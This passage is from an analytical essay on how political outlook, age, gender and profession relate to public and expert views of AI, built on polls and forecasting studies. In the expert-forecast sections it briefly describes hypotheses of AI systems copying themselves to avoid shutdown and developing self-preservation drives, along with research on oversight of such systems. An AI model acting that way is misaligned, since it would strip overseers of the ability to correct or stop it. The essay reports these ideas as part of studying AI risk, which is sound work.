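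The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults in late September about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast. People who expect the same progress can disagree about whether it is too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Republican in New Mexico who expected AI to keep progressing and said the speed didn't really bother her. The two parties' supporters gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

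The table below adds three results from 2026: Pew Research Center figures collected in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), an Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), and an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey described by ScienceBlog. The two Politico rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters.

| Answer | Kind of question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
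|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will harm my career opportunities and wages (The Washington Times) | Forecast | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | Forecast | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Roser) | Mixed | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | Mixed | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | Valuation | 76% | 54% | 22 |
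| Development should pause (The Express Tribune) | Policy | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Government has done too little (ScienceBlog) | Policy | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The gaps between the parties look smaller for forecasts than for valuations and policies, but different pollsters put these questions to different samples. In the Politico poll, the gap is 10 points on the forecast question and only 14 on the policy question. The gaps also depend on the answer options. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer if they can, as 37% did in the Pew survey, and that leaves less room for the parties to differ.

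An Economist/YouGov poll from late May suggests that the parties differ more over the effects of AI than over how capable it is. Republicans were about evenly split on whether AI reasons worse than people (43%) or at least as well (42%), while Democrats leaned towards "worse" (YouGov, 2026). Yet Democrats were more likely to expect AI to have at least some impact on their lives. This pattern is consistent with outlook mainly affecting the middle step of a forecast, from capability to consequences.

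Question wording changes the totals much more than party does. In the same May poll, 22% agreed with a statement adapted from Yudkowsky that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll from about the same time in which 27% of registered voters said human extinction from AI was likely. By September, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but that probably doesn't account for the full 46-point difference between the last two polls.

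People also don't seem to hold these forecasts firmly. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their top two issues, so nearly all of those who thought extinction likely were more concerned about something else. Some of the answers may be expressive responding, or just a way of saying that AI is frightening.

Sampling is another problem. Roser left out polls whose respondents sign themselves up, because such polls can produce absurd results. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. YouGov uses a sign-up panel, so its exact percentages deserve less trust than Pew's or AP-NORC's. Comparing one YouGov poll with another is safer, since much of the bias should be the same in both.

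### When the gap opened

There was little sign of the present partisan divide in 2023. In a YouGov poll from that August, summarised in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Where the parties clearly differed, Republicans were more worried.

Three sources show the change: Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), its later *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The YouGov row compares liberals and conservatives.

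| Answer | Earlier (Democrats / Republicans) | 2026 (Democrats / Republicans) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: 46% / 59% | 56% / 49% | 20 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023: 42% / 45% | 61% / 44% | 20 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024: 54% / 70% | 74% / 61% | 29 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024: 59% / 60% | 65% / 53% | 13 |

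In June 2025, nearly equal shares of Democrats (51%) and Republicans (50%) told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, and the parties' order then reversed. By then, small gaps had appeared on some forecasts. In a poll by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt the economy more than help it (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Even so, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) described AI that July as "not a polarized issue".

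The most obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump in January 2025. People may feel safer about AI when their own party is in power, much as they do about the economy. If this were the only cause, the views of Democrats and Republicans should have moved in opposite directions soon after the handover.

Trust in the government to regulate AI appears to depend partly on which party is in power. By March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, whereas in 2024 Republicans had been more sceptical than Democrats on a similar question. The shift may reflect the new administration's different policies rather than bias, since anyone forecasting how well the government would regulate AI should have taken those policies into account.

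Which party holds the presidency explains worries about the technology itself less well. Democrats' concern had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president. Between 2023 and 2026, liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points while conservatives' hardly changed. The news might have alarmed conservatives too if Trump had not been in office, but the polls can't show whether it would have.

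Trump's statements about AI may have mattered more than his party. Ortutay and Sanders report that he argued against slowing AI down, because China might gain an advantage, while the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Republicans who adopted this argument would have become less concerned about the speed of AI well after January 2025. In YouGov's poll from late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only 5 points. Four months later, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, though some of the increase could come from the change of pollster and wording.

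Some evidence also goes against the idea that people take their views on AI from party leaders. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better at it. These explanations are hard to separate with just one change of president to study. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and the gap reverses again, the White House explanation will look much stronger.

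### Expected job loss and the use of AI at work

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) can show whether Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs answer differently, which a party breakdown can't, because it uses the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveys many of the same American workers repeatedly. The first version, from February 2026, covers 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65, who gave 34,749 sets of answers between spring 2024 and the end of 2025. Bloom and Makridis count independents as supporters of the party they last named, and drop people who never named one.

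Bloom and Makridis find that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI in their work at least a few times a week in the last quarter of 2025. The gap was 4.8 points over the whole period they studied. When they compare people with the same level of education, it shrinks to 0.8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Their figures show where the other 4 points went. In their sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had finished college, and another 23% and 30% had some college education. Compared with workers of the same party who had never been to college, frequent use was 16.2 points more common among those who had finished and 5.3 points more common among those with some college. The differences in education therefore account for

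(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 = 4.0 points

of the original 4.8. When Bloom and Makridis also hold constant age, sex, race, family situation, occupation and industry, Democrats turn out to be 2.1 points *less* likely than Republicans to use AI often. The partisan gap in AI use is a composition effect.

Political outlook may influence what people study and where they work. If so, holding education and occupation constant also removes part of the effect of outlook. But an effect through education and work is much less direct than Republicans refusing to use AI because they are Republicans.

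Gallup asked people how likely it was that their own job would be eliminated within five years because of technology or AI. Their answers are close to a forecast, though without a numerical probability. In the first version of the analysis, which used data to the end of 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans said it was somewhat or very likely. If the parties didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 36% of the time, so the data gave little evidence of a party difference.

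The revised version includes data from the first quarter of 2026, by which time a 4.2-point gap had appeared. Bloom and Makridis identify this as the only difference that the compositional explanation does not account for. The gap is large given that only about one worker in eight had previously answered yes to the question. The gap in AI use, by contrast, was still about 5 points and still disappeared once they accounted for education.

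One quarter's results could mislead, but later polls also show a partisan divide over jobs. In the Axios-Harris poll that May, Democrats were 8 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages. In a September report that Roser cites, Pew researchers wrote that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs.

A long-standing difference in exposure to AI can't by itself explain the gap in expectations that opened between the parties in early 2026. Throughout 2024 and 2025, Democrats already worked in occupations slightly more exposed to AI and already used it more, yet the two parties' expectations were nearly the same. Party loyalty might explain the gap. So might layoffs in the particular offices where more Democrats work, which Bloom and Makridis's occupational categories are broad enough to miss. If layoffs were the cause, Democrats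 would have been responding sensibly to what they saw around them.

### Canada, Europe and beyond

People are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than on their own. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who read no political message first, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase the number. When they answered in their own words, only 37% were clearly pessimistic, and 30% said they didn't know or gave an answer that fitted no category.

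Battiston and colleagues studied why politicians in these countries had rarely made AI a political issue, and what would happen if they did. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out hopeful about AI, and the optimistic one on people who started out fearful, so opinions moved closer together.

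This is roughly how unbiased readers would respond, which suggests that most people weren't defending a fixed position on AI in late 2024. But the experiment used an invented politician, and voters may respond quite differently when the same argument comes from a president they dislike.

Sophie Borwein and colleagues found more signs of political sorting in a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada, which Dolan (2026) summarises in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to divide people into four groups based on their answers, and these groups aligned with existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted government to delay or prevent job losses, while more hopeful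 people preferred retraining and education.

Dolan suggests that voters adopt the views of their chosen leaders. But people's existing economic beliefs could produce the same pattern without any influence from leaders. A person who thinks firms replace workers whenever they can is likely both to expect AI to destroy jobs and to vote for a party that promises to protect workers. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

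British evidence suggests that political outlook matters most when AI is used for something people already disagree about politically. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), written for the British Social Attitudes series, measured outlook with two attitude scales instead of party. For each of eight uses of AI, it subtracted each respondent's concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score between −3 and +3. The most right-wing third scored 0.8 higher than the most left-wing third on using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare, and 0.7 higher on facial recognition by the police. The difference was only 0.1 on detecting cancer from scans, and there was none on driverless cars.

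The pattern is similar on the libertarian–authoritarian scale. People with authoritarian views scored 0.9 higher than libertarians on police facial recognition but 0.5 lower on driverless cars. Most of these differences remained after Sippy and colleagues accounted for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, though the associations were fairly weak.

These scores are valuations, and part of the disagreement is clearly about values. People on the left and right were about equally likely to see benefits in mental health chatbots (36% and 35%), but people on the left were more likely to be concerned about them (68% and 59%). Support for regulating AI was equally high on both sides.

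Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also found that ideology had little to do with people's views on regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. This preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky, but did not differ significantly by left–right position.

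This is hard to reconcile with the American polls, in which the parties are 14 to 24 points apart on policy. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Lundgren and Tallberg hold perceived risk constant when they estimate how ideology affects general support for regulation. Their estimate therefore leaves out any effect ideology has by making people see more risk. But that can't explain their result for choices between proposals, where they compared left and right directly.

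A more important difference is that asking people whether government has done too little about AI invites them to judge the Trump administration, while asking them to choose between two invented proposals doesn't. Left and right also mean different things in Brazil, China and the United States, so a divide that depends on American party politics could disappear in an average across seven countries. For now, the large gaps seem to be American, recent, and tied to questions about what those in power are doing.

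### Age, gender, education and AI use

People's expectations of AI differ much more by whether they use it than by party. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 62% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 13% of everyone else. For effects on society, the figures were 56% and 19%. In the EPIC poll, Democrats and Republicans were only 7 points apart on whether AI would hurt them personally.

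People who expect little from AI have less reason to try it, which may explain much of the difference in hopes between users and non-users. If using AI does make people more hopeful, it narrows the partisan gap, because Democrats are less hopeful than Republicans but about 5 points more likely to use AI often at work. If use caused the whole 37-point difference in hopes for society, that extra use alone would make Democrats about 2 points more hopeful than Republicans.

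Age differences are often as large as party differences, but younger people are more positive about AI than older people on some questions and more negative on others. In YouGov's late May poll, 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to affect their own lives positively, compared with 31% of older adults, 46% of Republicans of all ages and 37% of the whole country. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, republished by The Greek Courier (2026), voters aged 18 to 34 gave AI one of its worst ratings, with unfavourable views outnumbering favourable ones by 44 points.

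Young adults may expect more effects from AI, both good and bad. According to YouGov (2026), a poll from earlier in May found them more likely than older adults to believe that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, and also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. A person can consistently expect both, but this combination won't show up in a poll that measures only whether people are positive or negative about AI.

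Gender matters too, at least in combination with age. In the NBC poll, AI's net favourability was −41 among women aged 18 to 49 and +2 among men over 50. Net scores exaggerate such differences, because each percentage point of people who switch from favourable to unfavourable lowers the score by two points. The 43-point difference is equivalent to about 21 ordinary percentage points, which is close to the largest party gaps. Women also use AI less for many purposes. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 31% of men and 20% of women had used it to draft or proofread something.

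Education strongly predicts who uses AI, but its link with expectations is less clear. Sippy and colleagues found that ethnicity, digital skills, income and age were associated with how people in Britain weighed AI's benefits against its risks, but they don't list education. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation rose with education, income and age, and didn't differ between men and women.

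Some of the American partisan gap must therefore come from who belongs to each party. In Bloom and Makridis's sample, 54% of Democrats but only 40% of Republicans were women, and Democrats were nearly four years younger on average. Both differences would tend to make Democrats more negative about AI on questions like NBC's, even if party itself had no influence. The 24-point gap over "very serious" risks and the 22-point gap over speed are not adjusted for sex or age, so the part of each gap due to party itself could be noticeably smaller.

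## What is known about the politics of AI experts and forecasters

Pollsters routinely ask the public which party they support, but researchers who survey AI experts rarely report the experts' politics, so there is much less evidence about whether politics shapes expert forecasts than about whether it shapes public ones. There is better evidence about what experts disagree on. Most of that disagreement is about how a capable AI would affect the world, which is the part of a forecast where prior beliefs about economics matter most.

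### Which expert surveys recorded politics

The closest thing to a direct test is a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published in 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 41% of these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public, while 21% of the scientists and 4% of the public were simply positive. Bao's team also tested whether political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption were linked to these perceptions.

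For an earlier doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed US-based scientists who had published on AI and asked how likely AI was to have various effects. According to the abstract, scientists and the public saw similar risks, but scientists saw greater benefits. The abstract doesn't mention a political divide. Such answers resemble forecasts, but nobody can score them for accuracy without a probability and a date.

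Researchers who collect numerical forecasts from experts don't break their forecasts down by political views. The questionnaire that Karger and colleagues used has sections on AI progress, economic outcomes and policies, but none on party or ideology. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey, compares experts with the public and with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares people by occupation. O'Donovan and colleagues report their respondents' gender, employer, education and country.

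None of these studies shows whether an AI expert's politics predicts their forecasts. Asking experts whether they are Democrats or Republicans would not always be enough to find out. In the study by Karger and colleagues, for example, about 60% of the economists were based in Europe and only 35% in North America. Researchers would need a left–right scale, or preferably separate economic and social scales.

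### What economists disagree about

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of the US economy from 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They first gave overall forecasts of economic growth, the share of adults in the labour force and other outcomes, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The average economist gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

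This design makes it possible to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution of possible outcomes, then divided its variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes are spread, into four parts. For annual growth in the five years to 2030, the result was:

| Where the spread comes from | Share of variance |
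|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given a level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the same level of progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4% of it, and nearly all of that disagreement is about how AI would affect growth. For labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects also outweighs disagreement about AI progress, accounting for 39.7% of the variance compared with 0.2%. These economists mostly differ as Anna and Ben did in the earlier example, where both gave the same chance of advanced AI but different chances of large job losses if it arrived.

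The economists do disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them put the chance of the rapid scenario at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. This barely affects their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. Their median forecast is 3.3% a year with rapid progress, and averaging the medians for the other two scenarios gives about 2.3%. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% would therefore raise their growth forecast by only about

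(0.200 − 0.067) × (3.3 − 2.3) = 0.13 percentage points

By comparison, the middle half of the economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

The result would be different among people who expect more from AI. If rapid progress meant growth of 20% a year, the same disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would change the growth forecast by about 2.4 percentage points. This may partly explain why the economist Tom Cunningham, in a 2025 review of growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues discuss, reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

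Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could also be disagreement about AI. Each scenario combines progress in research, creative work, robotics and other areas, so two economists who both assume "rapid" progress might imagine machines with different abilities. The calculation would then count the resulting gap between their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues think this made little difference, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The respondents' forecasts are also lower than some from the AI industry, which Karger and colleagues suggest could be because respondents relied too heavily on the historical data in the survey.

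When the economists explained their forecasts, they mentioned historical growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population, government responses and how economies have absorbed earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues conclude that priors about economics and institutions shaped the forecasts more than the particular AI scenario did. This is consistent with outlook influencing forecasts through knowledge about institutions. But these priors needn't be political. An economist of any party may expect slow adoption after years of studying electrification.

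### Differences within groups and between them

You can tell fairly little about a person's forecast from their profession. The median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% among economists, AI experts and superforecasters, and 2.4% among the public. The middle half of economists ranged from 2.0% to 3.0%, so two economists picked at random would usually differ by more than the 0.1-point gap between the economists' median and the public's.

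The groups disagree more about what rapid AI progress would mean for 2050. In that scenario, AI experts expected economic growth of 5.3% a year, compared with 4.5% among the public, 4.0% among superforecasters and 3.5% among economists. They also expected 8% unemployment, while economists expected 6%. This gives some support to the idea that a forecaster's position affects their forecasts, though people who already expected a lot from AI may have chosen to work on it. AI experts also disagreed widely with one another, with the middle half of their growth forecasts running from 3.1% to 10%.

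Policy preferences divided the groups much more sharply. Karger and colleagues asked whether the government should guarantee a job to any adult who wanted one, and 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists said yes. If people's forecasts came mainly from their views on what governments should do, groups this far apart on a job guarantee should have differed more in their forecasts of growth and employment. This is only weak evidence against a political influence, because comparing group averages can miss a link between politics and forecasts among the economists themselves.

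The same data could provide a better test. The economists were almost evenly divided over a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to every adult, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against, or about 26 people on each side. Researchers could compare the two groups' forecasts, but the results would be hard to interpret, because someone who expects AI to destroy jobs has a reason to support a basic income whatever their politics. Looking first at the slow scenario would help, since AI gives people less reason to change their minds about the policy in that scenario.

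### The gap over human extinction

Experts and superforecasters disagree far more about catastrophe than about growth. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts as far out as 2100. They worked alone, then in teams within their own group, and then in mixed teams where they tried to persuade one another. Finally, they read another team's arguments.

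The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed in more than professional expertise. A person might give a higher estimate of extinction risk because they know more about AI, because their friends take the risk seriously, or because they joined a community that matched their existing worries.

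The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned experts through the effective altruism community and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

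The table gives the median forecasts of each side. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same chance, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI by 2100 that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
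| Chance that AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap between the two sides' estimates of the chance of catastrophe shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned side lowered its estimate. Many participants said their changes of mind had nothing to do with the arguments they heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

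Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about such behaviour but said a real demonstration would change their views. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one.

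Even so, participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points for the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Concerned participants most wanted to know about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Answering one side's question would therefore often leave the other side's views unchanged. Near-term economic effects, which feature heavily in political arguments about AI, made poor cruxes for both sides.

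As in the survey of economists, the two sides' forecasts of AI capability hardly differed. Both thought very powerful AI was likely by 2100, but their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far better than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Only the last question is close to ordinary politics, because the answer depends on how competent governments and companies are.

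The Forecasting Research Institute traced part of the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from past arrivals of a more intelligent species, such as the spread of humans across the continents, when many large mammals died out. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the results suggested that this willingness may have more to do with their position than their temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

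These look like differences in priors and standards of evidence, which a left–right scale would probably not measure. Social influence may also matter, because both groups said that seeing their peers change their minds would be highly informative. That is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it can also keep members of a mistaken group from changing their minds. The sceptics replied to more emails and met more deadlines, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggested studying whether personality affects these forecasts. The project had 11 people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it couldn't separate the effects of personality from those of politics, profession or friendship.

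### How forecasts looked in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated some of Karger and colleagues' questions with larger groups in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the earlier sample, but the economic forecasts were much the same. The panel had different members, so the higher figure doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The results fit the earlier finding that economists can disagree about AI progress without disagreeing much about growth.

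Between 19 May and 10 June, the panel answered questions about the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were sceptical about extinction in 2022, but they rate serious accidents and attacks as more likely than experts do, so they don't play down every danger from AI.

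Assumptions about AI progress matter more for forecasts of catastrophe than for forecasts of growth. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Two experts who agreed about the consequences of any given rate of progress could therefore give quite different estimates because they expected different rates. The finding that economists disagree mostly about AI's effects, rather than its rate of progress, can't be applied to extinction forecasts without a separate calculation.

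The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, India and the United Kingdom, will join them by 2040. An expert's opinion of the current American government could easily influence their answer, both by biasing it and by adding relevant knowledge. This question would be among the panel's most useful to break down by the experts' politics.

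### Familiarity, gender and employer

Field tested whether experts disagree because some know the arguments about AI risk and others don't. The beliefs of the 111 AI experts in the study, about two-thirds of them academics, clustered around two views of AI. Some saw it as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that may develop its own drives, including a drive to preserve itself.

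Experts who knew less about AI safety research tended towards the first picture. About 63% of the experts had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

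The link is fairly weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of it could be a composition effect. About 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, and they would naturally know the field's terms. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. That difference is large enough to produce a correlation of about −0.42 between working on safety and agreeing with the statement. If the correlation between working on safety and knowing the term were 0.5, which is a guess, this small group alone would produce a correlation of

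0.5 × (−0.42) = −0.21

between familiarity and the belief, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

It is also unclear whether reading about AI's dangers makes people worry, or whether people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, though the result resembles that of the eight-week project, in which well-informed people also kept their views.

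O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a much larger group. In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. When asked what worried them most about AI, 10.6% of respondents named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation, 7.1% jobs, and only about 3% existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives.

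The answers don't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, because people can take a danger seriously without it being their greatest worry. Field cites an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. A researcher could give that answer and still name misinformation as their main worry, perhaps because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities because they think it treats researchers as authorities on the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. But what people worry about depends partly on what they value, so a list of worries can't replace a forecast.

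Researchers' main worries were linked to their beliefs about the technology. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% and 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% and 10%). Some worries also differed by gender, with women twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% and 4%).

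Industry and academic researchers differed less than the interest explanation would suggest. Industry researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, but they were also slightly more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% versus 7%) and more likely to name hype (7% versus 4%). Similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) said AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work, an issue that directly affects company profits. The survey covered individual researchers, and company executives speaking in public may have stronger reasons to protect their employer.

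### Donations and communities

Political donations offer some indirect evidence about experts' politics. Employees of large American technology companies have for years given mostly to Democrats. The best-known donors in AI are more divided, and both parties' donors include people who worry about AI and people who are optimistic about it. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI and has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10–20%, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Marc Andreessen, who dismisses such fears, also backed Trump. Reid Hoffman, an investor who is optimistic about AI, is a major Democratic donor, and so is Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has funded much of the research on AI risk.

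Four rich men are too few to generalise from, but they show that each combination of party and outlook exists. Donations are also a poor measure of belief. Most people who work in AI give nothing, and those who give may want influence more than a party's victory. Some of the largest recent donations concern AI policy itself. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Each group backs candidates from both parties.

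The communities most associated with fear of AI lean left or libertarian. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right. LessWrong's surveys in the 2010s found mostly liberals, social democrats and libertarians, with very few conservatives. Members of both communities tend to give high estimates of AI risk, but this doesn't show that their politics raises their estimates. Most people with those politics belong to neither community, and members have much in common besides politics.

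Comparing members of the same community would be more informative, since it would hold much of this constant. If only 3% of members are on the right, though, a survey of 1,000 would include about 30 of them.

### How many experts a test would need

Suppose researchers asked the 69 economists in the study by Karger and colleagues to place themselves on a left–right scale, then calculated the correlation with their forecasts. Even if politics had a real influence, a small sample could easily miss it. By convention, researchers want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a sample of n people, the smallest correlation that meets this standard is approximately

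r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that barely changes small numbers and keeps large ones below 1. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance of detection. For 69 people, 2.80 / √66 is 0.345, and r is 0.33.

| Sample | People | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
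| 2023 project on AI risk (Forecasting Research Institute) | 22 | 0.57 |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 38 | 0.44 |
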